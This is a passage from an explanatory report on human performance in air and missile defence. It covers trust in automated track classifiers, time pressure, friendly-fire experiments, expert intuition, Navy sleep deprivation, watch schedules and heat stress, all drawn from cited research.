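Evidence is mixed on whether explanations from the machine help people catch its mistakes. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs lead people to question the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of mental effort to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

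This could happen at a console. Suppose the computer labels a track as a missile and displays the explanation that the object is fast, descending and not answering IFF. If the computer has built the track wrongly, the speed and descent are wrong too, but the explanation still fits the label. The operator spends two or three of the 8.6 seconds reading it and becomes more confident in the wrong label. An explanation would be more useful if it also showed evidence against the label, such as a friendly flight due on the same route.

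### Rejecting advice that is right

Operators can also distrust a good machine and override it without cause. Psychologists call this tendency algorithm aversion, and automation researchers call the result disuse. In their experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted a case whenever a participant rejected the AI's correct recommendation and kept a wrong answer. Frequent false alarms often cause this distrust. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people also become more distrustful after seeing a system fail, even if it is normally very reliable.

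Both high and low self-confidence can lead people to misjudge a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues in which people with high self-confidence were liable to reject good advice, while those who lacked confidence sometimes blamed themselves for the machine's errors and kept relying on it even when it performed poorly. Training that raises operators' confidence without improving their skill could therefore replace overreliance with the rejection of good advice.

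Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. To limit blame, an uncertain operator may therefore prefer to do nothing, which prevents the shot in semi-automatic mode and allows it in automatic mode.

Needless overrides are especially harmful during a raid. If half of the tracks are hostile, 990 of every 1,000 "hostile" labels from the 99% accurate classifier in the earlier example are right. An operator who rejected 100 of those labels at random would, on average, prevent one wrongful engagement and let 99 attackers through. To do better, the operator needs information about the track that the computer lacks, and needs it in time to act.

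## What does hurry do to the quality of a decision?

An operator with 8.6 seconds to check a track can decide early, on whatever evidence has come in, or keep looking and risk deciding too late. People generally make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Experience eases the trade-off, but only in situations a person has had the chance to learn.

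### Deciding before the evidence is in

A common explanation is that people accumulate evidence until one answer leads the other by a required amount, called the decision threshold. Each glance at a track adds a little evidence, some of it misleading, because radar measurements fluctuate and harmless aircraft sometimes behave suspiciously. People in a hurry lower the threshold, so they decide sooner, but a few misleading glances are enough to produce the wrong answer.

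Suppose that an operator takes in one piece of evidence every half-second, and that each piece points to the right answer 70% of the time. The operator decides as soon as one answer is k pieces ahead. The chance of deciding correctly is then:

share of right decisions = 1 ÷ [1 + (0.3 ÷ 0.7)^k]

| Lead required, k | Right decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 84% | 1.7 s |
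| 3 | 93% | 3.2 s |
| 4 | 97% | 4.7 s |

The first extra second or so prevents many errors, and later seconds prevent fewer. The averages don't show how slow some decisions are. With a required lead of 4, about one check in ten would still be unfinished after 8.6 seconds.

These figures are invented and are based on the assumption that errors in the evidence are random. If the computer has built the track wrongly, the operator sees the same error at every look, and waiting only makes the operator more confident in the wrong track.

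An operator who expects an attack needs less evidence to judge a track hostile. Suppose a decision requires a lead of three pieces of evidence, but this operator starts with "hostile" one piece ahead. The operator then recognises a hostile track in 2.3 seconds on average instead of 3.2, and misses 3% of hostile tracks instead of 7%. But the share of harmless tracks that the operator judges hostile rises from 7% to 18%.

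### Failing to hold fire

Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, tested how expectation affects shooting. They gave students infrared guns and sent them around one floor of a building, where research assistants waited with their own guns. Assistants wearing hats were enemies and those without hats were friends, but all of them aimed at the student. The students shot 3.6% of the friends when 11% of the people were enemies, 4.8% when half were enemies, and 23.5% when 89% were enemies. They never failed to fire at an enemy. The 23.5% figure is very rough, because the researchers could use only seven students' results and each student met just four friends in that condition.

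A second experiment, with 13 students, had many more trials. Each student stood in a hallway while an assistant in a balaclava stepped into a doorway every four seconds. The assistant's cap faced forward to signal a friend and backward to signal an enemy. In a computer version, the same students pulled the trigger either for every digit from 1 to 9 except 3, or only for 3.

| | 89% call for a shot | 11% call for a shot |
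|---|---|---|
| Doorway: friends shot | 33% | 1.2% |
| Doorway: enemies not shot | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Doorway: time to fire | 1.11 s | 1.25 s |
| Digits: wrong shots | 55% | 0.3% |
| Digits: time to fire | 0.32 s | 0.40 s |

The students hardly ever shot a friend when most of the people were friends, so they could evidently tell friends from enemies. But when most were enemies, the students became more willing to fire. Those who fired fastest also tended to shoot the most friends, although 13 students are too few to establish how strong that link is.

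Leaning towards firing can be sensible when most tracks are hostile. In the invented example, if 89 of every 100 tracks are hostile, the head start reduces total errors from about 7 to about 4, but it raises the number of harmless tracks judged hostile from 0.8 to 2. An operator who tries to be right as often as possible may therefore cause more wrongful engagements.

Some researchers think people make these errors because a repetitive task makes them stop taking in what they see. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, tested this idea with 78 people and the digit task. They showed each digit for only 0.05 seconds and then covered it with a pattern, so anyone who missed it could not look again. Some participants could respond at once, while others had to wait until 0.45 seconds after the digit appeared.

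When nearly every digit called for a response, people who could respond at once wrongly responded to 38% of the 3s, compared with 26% for those who had to wait. A pause of less than half a second prevented almost a third of the wrong responses without showing people anything new. It made no significant difference to how well they distinguished the digits, but it made them more cautious about responding, which in terms of the example seems to mean a smaller head start.

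Results conflict on whether extra mental load increases friendly fire. Edgar (2020), in *Real life does not always get in the way*, describes an experiment by Munnik and colleagues in which extra load did not increase friendly fire but made people worse at shooting the targets they were supposed to hit. Head and Helton used the same memory task to add load and found that people wrongly responded more often.

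None of these experiments tested trained air defence crews, and the students in Wilson and colleagues' study had little or no experience with firearms. On an ordinary day, a crew's situation resembles the condition with mostly friends, in which wrongful shots were rare. A raid is closer to the condition with mostly foes, especially if a friendly aircraft appears after an operator has approved several engagements in a row. But approving an engagement takes more steps than pulling a trigger, which may give the operator time to stop.

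### How experienced officers decide

Experts can be both faster and more accurate than novices, as the expert aircrew were in the French targeting experiment. An expert may get better evidence from each glance. If each piece of evidence in the example pointed the right way 90% of the time instead of 70%, an operator who required a lead of only 2 would decide in 1.2 seconds on average and be right 99% of the time.

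The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed commanders of firefighting crews to study how experts decide so quickly. Klein (1993) recounts in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that the commanders insisted they hardly ever compared options, although he and his colleagues had expected them to narrow their choice to perhaps two and compare those.

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar type, and so knows which goals are sensible, which cues matter, what should happen next, and what response is usual. In a simple case, the person carries out that response. If the stakes are high or the case is complicated, the person first imagines carrying it out, looks for flaws, and adapts or rejects it before considering another. The aim is to find an action that will work, even if it is not the best available.

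Klein describes a warship whose crew feared that Iranian fighters were about to attack. The obvious response was to fire chaff, which distracts enemy missiles. The electronic warfare officer imagined what would follow and rejected the idea. His ship lay between the fighters and the flagship it was defending, so the chaff might have sent the missiles towards the flagship.

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, looked for the same pattern among crews of US Navy cruisers with the Aegis air defence system. They interviewed 31 experienced people about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements of what was going on. The officers made all 103 by matching what they observed to familiar features or by building a story that explained it. When they chose what to do, they generated 95% of their options by recognition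 and compared several options in only 5% of these decisions.

In one incident that Kaempf's team reviewed, two Iranian F-4 fighters directed their fire-control radars at an Aegis cruiser. The commander tried to imagine how a pilot who meant to attack would behave, and these pilots were behaving differently. He concluded that they were harassing him. He sent radio warnings, broke the fighters' radar locks and told his crew to look for signs of a missile launch, such as a sudden turn away. He also set a minimum distance at which he would prepare to engage the fighters. The fighters eventually left.

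The commander settled on one interpretation but prepared for the possibility that it was wrong. He could do this because he had time to watch the fighters and enough distance to set a limit on their approach. A commander facing a Mach 3 missile that has just cleared the horizon has much less time and distance.

The interviews are good evidence that experienced officers seldom compare options, but they do not establish how often the officers' first ideas are right. People remember some incidents better than others, and they may describe a confused decision as more orderly than it was. Klein also reports a test in which chess players of medium ability said aloud each move they considered. The first moves they mentioned were far better than chance. However, a chess player can see the whole board, while an air defence officer may be looking at a track that the computer has misclassified.

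### When quick judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had mostly studied its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that reliable intuition requires two things. The surroundings must offer cues that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen, and people must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who predict the prices of individual stocks do not, because the market offers almost no reliable cues.

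Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as activities in which good cues exist but the outcome remains uncertain. Missile defence has some very regular cues. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, and crews can see simulated ones many times in training. Cues to a pilot's intentions, or to where a glide vehicle will turn, are much harder to learn, especially when an enemy is trying to mislead the crew.

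Operators get poor feedback outside the simulator. An operator who judges a track harmless is nearly always right, so weeks of correct judgements are little evidence of whether the operator would recognise an attack. Simulators can provide frequent attacks and immediate feedback, but operators learn from the cues that the scenario's designers chose to include.

Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunch that they were about to develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. A crew could mislead itself in a similar way. If it warns an unknown aircraft and the aircraft turns away, the crew may conclude that the pilot had meant to attack, when the aircraft was an airliner that had reached a bend in its route.

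Skill at one part of a job does not guarantee skill at another. An operator who recognises a ballistic missile immediately may still have no reliable sense of when the computer has mislabelled a friendly aircraft as one. The operator may not notice this gap in skill, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a correct one. Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel confident when the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak, as when several readings come from one faulty track.

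The case for relying on people is also weaker when cues are very regular. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms outperform people in highly predictable situations, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. Recognising a ballistic missile on an ordinary arc may be such a situation. An operator has more opportunity to contribute when an aircraft is ambiguous, but intuition for such tracks is also harder to train.

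### How naval crews judge a track

Research on US Navy crews provides more detail about what officers recognise. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise studies of personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles on Aegis ships. The studies identified 18 cues, but people typically used only 6 to 13 of them for any one aircraft. The researchers gave the most weight to cues that people consulted often and early. The first six were:

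1. the country the aircraft probably came from;
2. its IFF signals;
3. intelligence reports;
4. its height;
5. how close it was to a commercial air route;
6. its radar emissions.

Speed, course and distance were among the other twelve. This order makes sense for telling an airliner from a fighter, the kind of judgement the studies examined, but it may suit missiles less well. A sea-skimming missile may appear with no intelligence report and no clear origin, while its speed and course are available as soon as the radar has a track.

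The officers seemed to begin with an idea of what kind of aircraft they were dealing with. Each kind came with a starting level of threat and a range of expected readings. An airliner, for example, should be high and near an air route. The better an aircraft matched these expectations, the less threatening the officers considered it.

When a reading did not fit the kind of aircraft the officers thought they were seeing, they showed no sign of changing their minds. In about 36% of such cases, they explained the reading away or suggested what the pilot might be trying to do. They did adjust the threat level, and a single unexpected reading among the six main cues could be enough to change it. Individual cues influenced them more than the overall pattern.

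Keeping a first judgement is risky if it is wrong, but it can be reasonable, because most aircraft are harmless and many odd readings have innocent causes. The officers did rate enemy tracks as more threatening than friendly ones. The findings do not cover how often officers kept a wrong judgement for too long, or whether a short deadline made this more likely.

Liebhaber and Feher also describe a computer model that imitates the officers' method. It checks the six main cues first, and others only if something is unexpected. On a threat scale from 1 to 7, it adds 0.2 for an aircraft near the coast flying at 250 knots and 1.8 for one flying at 500. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This suggests that the model captures how officers judge threats, so it may also reproduce their mistakes.

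The order in which information arrives can also affect judgement. Liebhaber and Feher cite experiments that found this effect in both Navy and Patriot officers. An early, wrong report may therefore still influence a decision after better evidence arrives.

### What the Navy's research programme changed

The US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski) reported early results on how officers decide under highly complex conditions. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the errors that experienced teams made in the programme's simulations.

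Many of these errors were failures of memory. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole scenario, whatever new information arrived. Time pressure and ambiguous information made these biases worse. The tests are more relevant evidence that hurry harms a missile crew's judgement than the student experiments are, but Morrison and colleagues give no error rates for them.

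The programme then built a display to reduce the load on memory. It plotted each track's past height and distance, showed the crew's planned actions for such a track on a timeline, and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display in a simulator. The test focused on the captain and the tactical action officer, who worked together on the main decisions. Each team completed two scenarios with the display and two without it, all peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks in a short time. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, and were significantly more likely to take defensive action against imminent threats in time. Late in a scenario, they identified critical tracks about as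 well without it, perhaps because the threats had become obvious.

The teams spent less time telling each other basic facts about tracks, probably because they could read them on the display. These improvements came after only brief training and two practice scenarios. TADMUS also covered individual and team training, but this experiment tested only the display and could not separate the effects of the display's individual features.

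It is less clear whether the display would prevent wrongful engagements. The officers rated the list of evidence highly for this purpose, but the number of tracks they warned or illuminated with radar did not change. Several subject matter experts argued that this number may be a poor measure of performance, because commanders may consider such provocative actions inappropriate against certain tracks.

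The officers mostly used the parts of the display they could take in quickly. They found the list of evidence very helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but a crew with 8.6 seconds might not have that time.

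## What does lost sleep do to a crew on watch?

Most of the volunteers in the experiments on vigilance and reaction time were rested, but ships and missile batteries keep watch around the clock, and their crews are often short of sleep. Lost sleep does the most harm to steady attention, which is what a quiet watch mainly requires.

### Time awake and the body clock

Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe two processes that govern alertness. Pressure to sleep builds up for as long as a person is awake and drains away during sleep. Separately, a clock in the brain promotes wakefulness on a cycle of about 24 hours, most strongly in the early evening and least in the early morning. Roughly:

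sleepiness = pressure from time awake − push from the body clock

During the day, the body clock promotes wakefulness more strongly as sleep pressure builds, so alertness stays fairly level. At night, that signal weakens while sleep pressure keeps rising, so an operator who has been awake since the previous morning is sleepiest in the hours before dawn. By mid-morning, the same operator may feel better without having slept, because the body clock has started to promote wakefulness again.

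In the standard model, sleep pressure falls fastest when it is highest. Suppose the share removed after t hours of sleep is 1 − e^(−t/4), where 4 is a round number chosen for illustration. Eight hours of sleep then remove 86% of the pressure and a two-hour nap removes 39%, so the nap removes almost half as much in a quarter of the time.

### Counting lapses

The usual measure of sleepiness at work is the psychomotor vigilance test. For ten minutes, signals appear at irregular intervals of a few seconds, and a person presses a button as soon as each one appears. A lapse is a response that takes half a second or longer.

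A half-second response would use only 6% of the 8.6 seconds available for a human check in the Mach 3 example, but some take much longer. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* counts responses over three seconds separately, as microsleeps, and a single one would use more than a third of the 8.6 seconds.

Van Dongen and Dinges report an experiment in which 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours and took the test every two hours. They lapsed more often with each day, and more often at night than in the daytime. Even the fastest tenth of their responses slowed, but by less than a tenth of a second. Tired people can therefore respond almost as quickly as ever between lapses, so an officer who questions a tired operator may get a prompt answer and be wrongly reassured.

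### Two weeks of short nights

Crews often go weeks with too little sleep but seldom go three nights without any. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* explains that researchers have studied total deprivation more often, partly because it produces large effects sooner.

*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes a laboratory experiment closer to life at sea. For 14 days, healthy adults spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night. Lapses barely increased in the eight-hour group but kept rising in the other two, fastest in the four-hour group. By the end, the four-hour group lapsed almost as often as the men who stayed awake for 88 hours had lapsed during the daytime. Two weeks of six hours or less a night produced deficits as large as those after one or two nights without sleep.

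The participants largely failed to notice their own decline. Their sleepiness ratings jumped at the start, then hardly rose, and did not differ clearly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. Asking operators whether they feel fit for a watch is therefore a poor test after the first few days of short sleep.

These participants kept getting worse, which the simple model of sleep pressure can't explain. In that model, higher pressure drains faster, so people on short nights should settle at a new level within days. The harm may come from accumulated extra time awake, since lapses rose almost in proportion to the hours people spent awake beyond about 15.8 a day. By that rule, someone who sleeps 5.25 hours a day builds up 2.9 extra hours daily, or about 41 in two weeks. Alternatively, the brain may gradually become more sensitive to lost sleep.

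A later experiment, *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, compared sleep schedules of five hours and six and a half hours. Lapses increased at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level in the five-hour group but hardly changed in the other. A schedule that looks safe in a one-week exercise could therefore wear a crew down on a long deployment.

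Recovery also takes longer after many short nights. The men who had been awake for 88 hours were almost back to normal after two nights with seven hours in bed. After two weeks of short nights, two nights with eight hours in bed were not enough for a full recovery on average, although a few especially vulnerable people may account for that.

Practice can hide the effects of lost sleep. On a test of adding and subtracting, the four-hour group's scores held steady for the whole two weeks. Only comparison with the eight-hour group, which steadily improved, showed that the others should have improved too. A sleep-deprived crew learning a new console might likewise appear unaffected.

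Some researchers have argued that people need much less than eight hours of sleep. The sleep scientist Jim Horne proposed that only the early "core" of a night's sleep is essential, and first put it at four to five hours. He later raised the figure to six after seeing evidence of cumulative harm. Van Dongen and colleagues point out that many older studies found little or no effect from short sleep, but few of them kept people in the laboratory to make sure they slept only the allotted hours and took no caffeine.

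People differ in how well they cope with lost sleep. In a 45-day simulated space mission described in *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions*, participants did worse on the vigilance test after five hours of sleep than after eight, but the difference was not significant among the best third of performers.

### Which abilities suffer most

Lim and Dinges, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined results from 70 articles published up to 2008, covering 1,533 participants. Most participants had gone 24 to 48 hours without sleep. The table gives the average decline in performance relative to the spread in scores.

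| Ability | Decline in accuracy | Decline in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | 0.76 (lapses) | 0.73 |
| Working memory | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Complex attention | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Short-term memory | 0.38 | not measured |
| Processing speed | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.13 (not significant) | not measured |

So a tired operator may reason quite well about a track but be slow to notice it. The estimate for reasoning rests on only a dozen results, too few to rule out a modest decline. Lim and Dinges also left out studies of decision making because the studies' methods differed too much to combine.

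One explanation for this ranking is that dull tasks suffer most because people have to force themselves to keep paying attention. Another is that lost sleep particularly impairs the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain that plans and restrains actions. Both could be true, but the second would be more worrying for an operator who has to stop a shot.

Newer research supports the ranking. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found that both repeated short nights and a night without sleep harmed sustained attention more than working memory. The findings on total deprivation should therefore apply, at least broadly, to crews who sleep too little every night.

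Lost sleep also makes it harder to learn. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, a pair of meta-analyses, found that losing sleep before learning something impaired memory more (average effect size 0.62) than losing it afterwards (0.28). A tired crew would therefore probably remember less of a briefing on the day's friendly flights, and so be less able to catch the computer's mistakes.

The evidence is less clear on whether tired people act when they should hold back. In one study that Lim and Dinges collected, people were slightly less accurate on a test of withholding a response after a night without sleep, but another study found no loss of accuracy after 48 hours without sleep. Choong, Byrne and colleagues did a meta-analysis of such tests because the results were so inconsistent. In *Neural indicators of sleep loss and sleep propensity in male military trainees*, trainees had more lapses and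 slower reactions in a week when they slept 5.4 hours a night than in one when they slept 7.4. They did not make significantly more false starts, which are presses before any signal appears. So far there is better evidence that fatigue causes missed attacks than that it causes wrongful engagements.

### Tired teams

In an air defence crew, a rested or more attentive member might make up for a tired one. In *Effects of Fatigue on Simulation-Based Team Decision Making Performance*, Barnes, Coovert and colleagues (2004) kept ten teams of three awake overnight, all US Air Force officers waiting to train as air battle managers. After a week of preparation, the teams worked from the evening until late the next morning on eight simulated missions of 40 minutes each. One member controlled reconnaissance drones, another the fighters, and the third the bombers and jamming aircraft. They hunted missile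 launchers in some missions and ships or air defence sites in others.

Barnes and colleagues reported that scores fell by 0.8 points for each unit of time awake, even though practice should have raised them. The result is preliminary. They describe no rested teams for comparison, and they print the coefficient as positive but interpret it as a decline. They also seem to have counted each team's score once for every member, turning 80 scores into 240 observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

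Other evidence suggests that teamwork protects against fatigue. Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued* describes a study of 171 British officer cadets who solved maths problems either before training or after exhausting drills, night watches and lack of sleep. Tired cadets did worse than alert ones when they worked alone, but tired teams did as well as alert teams. However, teammates who check each other's work can catch arithmetic errors but not a track that nobody has noticed. Fatigue may also impair teamwork. Lutton (2026) reports a study in which people cooperated less after 21 hours awake and overestimated how well their team was working.

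A second watcher is still valuable, but fatigue can quickly reduce the benefit. Suppose that two rested operators are each inattentive 2% of the time, independently of each other. Both are then inattentive at once 0.04% of the time. If fatigue raises each operator's rate to 10%, both are inattentive 1% of the time, so a fivefold increase in individual lapses makes a joint lapse 25 times as likely. The percentages are invented, but the squaring holds for any pair whose lapses are independent.

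### How much sailors sleep

The US Navy told Congress in March 2023 that its surface sailors averaged 5.25 hours of sleep a day, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Navy's standard requires that sailors have at least 7.5 hours available for sleep. They had 6.26 hours, HSToday reported from the same review, and slept for 84% of that time. Sleeping for the same share of 7.5 hours would give them about 6.3 hours, so meeting the standard would help but still leave many of them short of sleep.

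Officers may sleep no better. GAO estimated from a 2020 survey that 67% of officers slept five hours or less a day on their most recent deployment, and 14% slept seven or more. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that only 40% of surface ships had adopted a seven-hour minimum for sleep, and fewer than 20% had limited the working day to 12 hours. GAO found that the Navy routinely gives ships fewer people than it found necessary in its own studies. Fatigue was also a concern aboard USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down an American fighter in 2024.

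These figures are for whole crews, with no separate figures for the people at air defence consoles. The nearest figures for soldiers in missile batteries are broader still, covering service members in general. GAO's *Military Readiness* reports that in Defense Department surveys over more than a decade, most service members reported sleeping six hours or less a night.

Wrist sensors have recorded somewhat more sleep than the Navy's figure of 5.25 hours. In *The Sleep Regularity Index*, Guzzetti, Matsangas and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from 218 volunteers on four US Navy warships in 2017, who slept 6.6 hours a day on average. Individuals ranged from 4.0 to 9.4 hours, and 86% split their sleep into more than one period a day. The difference from the Navy's figure may reflect different ships, years or methods. Both figures are below the recommended seven hours.

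### Fixed and rotating watches

A watch schedule determines when sailors can sleep as well as for how long. On a "5/15" schedule, they stand watch for five hours and then have fifteen hours off. The cycle lasts 20 hours, so each watch starts four hours earlier in the day than the last. A sailor who starts at midnight starts the next watch at 20:00, then at 16:00, and returns to midnight after five days. A "3/9" schedule has a 12-hour cycle, so the watches fall at the same times every day.

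Both schedules need four teams and average six hours on watch a day, which makes them a fair comparison. Guzzetti and colleagues compared them with an index based on how often a person is in the same state, asleep or awake, at the same time on consecutive days:

regularity index = 2 × (percentage of time in the same state) − 100

| Schedule | Type | Sleep per day | Regularity index |
|---|---|---|---|
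| Day work | fixed | 7.0 h | 75 |
| 3 on, 9 off | fixed | 6.6 h | 72 |
| 6 on, 18 off | fixed | 7.0 h | 70 |
| 5 on, 15 off | rotating | 6.9 h | 43 |

The rotating sailors slept about as long as the others but at much less regular times. Their index of 43 means that their state, asleep or awake, matched their state 24 hours earlier about 72% of the time, compared with 86% for sailors on the 3/9 schedule. The earlier naval studies that Guzzetti and colleagues review, many by Nita Shattuck and Panagiotis Matsangas of the Naval Postgraduate School, also found that sailors on fixed watches did not consistently sleep longer.

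Irregular sleep leaves the body clock out of step with the watch schedule. *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments* cites a study of nuclear submariners whose normal daily rhythm in mood disappeared during a ten-week patrol. Guzzetti and colleagues cite evidence that irregular sleep may harm performance even more than short sleep does, but their reanalysis includes no data on reaction times or lapses. It therefore supports fixed schedules as a way to make sleep more regular, but is only indirect evidence that they improve watchkeeping. The sailors in the reanalysis also followed the schedules assigned on their ships, so other differences between jobs and ships could have affected the results.

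Fixed schedules have drawbacks. Sailors on 3/9 typically slept 3.9 hours at a stretch, compared with 4.7 hours on 5/15. The 6/18 schedule allowed 4.9 hours at a stretch, but only 13 sailors in the study followed it, and a six-hour watch is far longer than the half-hour in which most of the vigilance decrement occurs. A fixed schedule also puts the same people on watch before dawn every night. They can adapt only if drills and meetings do not interrupt their sleep during the day.

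### Can an alarm cancel the effect?

Alarm at an attack might restore the attention that a tired operator loses on a dull watch. Lim and Dinges note that highly demanding tests often show no effect after a short period without sleep, and that early researchers attributed this to novelty and motivation. The men in the 88-hour experiment also kept most of their top speed. A tired operator who knows that a missile is coming can therefore probably work well for a short time.

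Such bursts are less dependable after longer periods without sleep. Lim and Dinges describe an older meta-analysis by Pilcher and Huffcutt in which lost sleep at first impaired performance on simple tasks more than on complex ones, but the pattern reversed after about 45 hours awake. No published experiment appears to have tested sleep-deprived air defence crews under real attack. Military field exercises come closer to that stress, but they often add heat and hunger, so the effect of lost sleep is hard to isolate.

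When the computer misses an attacker, no alarm sounds, and the crew depends on the steady attention that lost sleep damages most. A burst of effort also cannot recover what the operator failed to take in at the briefing.

Some of the crew may be asleep when the alarm sounds. People think poorly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which is worse at night and after much lost sleep. Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea* reports that the Naval Postgraduate School has been studying it. A sleeping sailor cannot help against a Mach 3 missile that arrives 27 seconds after clearing the horizon. Sleep inertia matters more when a satellite gives 15 minutes' warning, because sleeping crew members then have time to wake and take over consoles.

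### Naps, caffeine and forecasts

Naps help most when a full night's sleep is impossible. In another part of the 88-hour experiment, 13 men could nap for two hours every 12 hours, once in the afternoon and once before dawn. Their lapses increased only slightly, far less than those of the men who had no naps. But they performed badly immediately after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, so an operator should wake well before taking over a console. Van Dongen and Dinges suggest that naps of about ten minutes may help a little without noticeable sleep inertia. The men's naps gave them at most four hours of sleep a day, and the two-week experiment indicates how badly people perform if they sleep that little for long.

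Caffeine blocks the action of adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking and promotes sleep. This masks the need for sleep but doesn't reduce it. The body typically takes about five hours to clear half a dose, so half the caffeine in a coffee drunk at 04:00 is still in the body at 09:00, when the operator may be trying to sleep. Air forces have also given pilots stronger stimulants, such as modafinil and dextroamphetamine, on long missions. These also delay sleep but can't replace it, and a crew that relies on them every night risks making its sleep debt worse. The better sleep experiments exclude caffeine, so a coffee-drinking crew may at first decline less than the participants did.

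Commanders can also try to forecast fatigue with mathematical models, which estimate a person's alertness hour by hour from recent sleep and the time of day. These estimates can show that a planned schedule puts a worn-out team on watch before dawn. Their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions. For example, a model that assumes sleep pressure levels off within days would wrongly predict that a crew on short nights stops getting worse. Forecasts for individuals are harder because people differ in how much sleep they need and how badly they cope without it. The models also need data on how much each sailor has slept. Military Times (2023) reported that the Navy now requires ships to collect fatigue data systematically, but GAO listed limited real-time data among the remaining obstacles, along with crew shortages and persistent problems with mattresses.

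## What do heat, cold, ship motion and protective suits add?

Most air defence operators work in cooled rooms. A Patriot crew normally sits in an air-conditioned shelter, and a warship's combat information centre needs cooling for its electronics. Operators get hot when the cooling fails or when the threat of a chemical attack means they have to wear sealed suits. They get cold when a battery deploys in winter and its heating fails. A ship's crew also has to keep working when rough seas move the ship. Operators in these conditions are often short of sleep as well.

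### Heat

The body sheds heat mainly by sweating. In hot, humid air, sweat evaporates slowly, so core temperature, normally about 37 °C, starts to rise. Discomfort also draws attention away from the task.

*A Meta-Analysis of Performance Response Under Thermal Stressors* (Hancock, Ross and Szalma, 2007) combined 49 publications comparing people in heat or cold with people at room temperature. Heat lowered performance by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical person at about the 39th percentile of people working at room temperature. The effect varied widely between tasks, and a few extreme studies heavily influence the average. In the table, a minus sign means people did worse in the heat.

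| Task | Accuracy, all studies | Accuracy, without outliers | Speed, all studies | Speed, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | −0.41 | −0.30 | −0.91 | −0.20 |
| Cognitive | −0.27 | −0.15 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Psychomotor | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.68 | +0.25 |

Most of the apparent slowing on perceptual tasks came from two studies. On psychomotor tasks, which involve skilled movement, people in the heat worked faster but less accurately.

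The length of exposure also matters. Combining heat and cold and excluding outliers, Hancock and colleagues found a loss of 0.28 for exposures under an hour and 0.71 for exposures of one to two hours. Performance did not decline steadily further with longer exposures, probably in part because people can tolerate only milder temperatures for that long.

Newer work disagrees with the older meta-analysis about which abilities heat impairs most. Erez, Moran and Ketko (2026), in *Sleep Restriction and Heat Stress as Compounded Risks to Military Cognitive Readiness*, conclude that moderate heat leaves simple reactions largely intact and mainly threatens working memory, flexible thinking and the ability to hold back a response. An experiment by Gaoua, Racinais and colleagues (2011), in *Alterations in cognitive performance during passive hyperthermia are task dependent*, is consistent with this.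 Sixteen people sat in air at 50 °C until their core temperature averaged 38.6 °C. Their working memory got worse, but their attention did not. If this holds at a console, a hot operator would notice a track about as well as usual but find it harder to remember a flight plan while checking the track against it. The perceptual losses in the meta-analysis point the other way, but they are much weaker without the outliers.

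Researchers also disagree about the core temperature at which heat begins to impair performance. According to *Shifting focus*, a review of how people adapt to heat, performance tends to improve until core temperature reaches about 38.5 °C, levels off, and declines above about 39 °C, with complex tasks declining first. Gaoua and colleagues' participants had already lost some working memory at 38.6 °C. But in a study described in *Do extreme temperatures affect cognition?*, firefighters improved on tests after 40 minutes of search and rescue in temperatures of up to 115 °C, even though their core temperatures reached 41 °C. Excitement or practice at the tests may have helped them.

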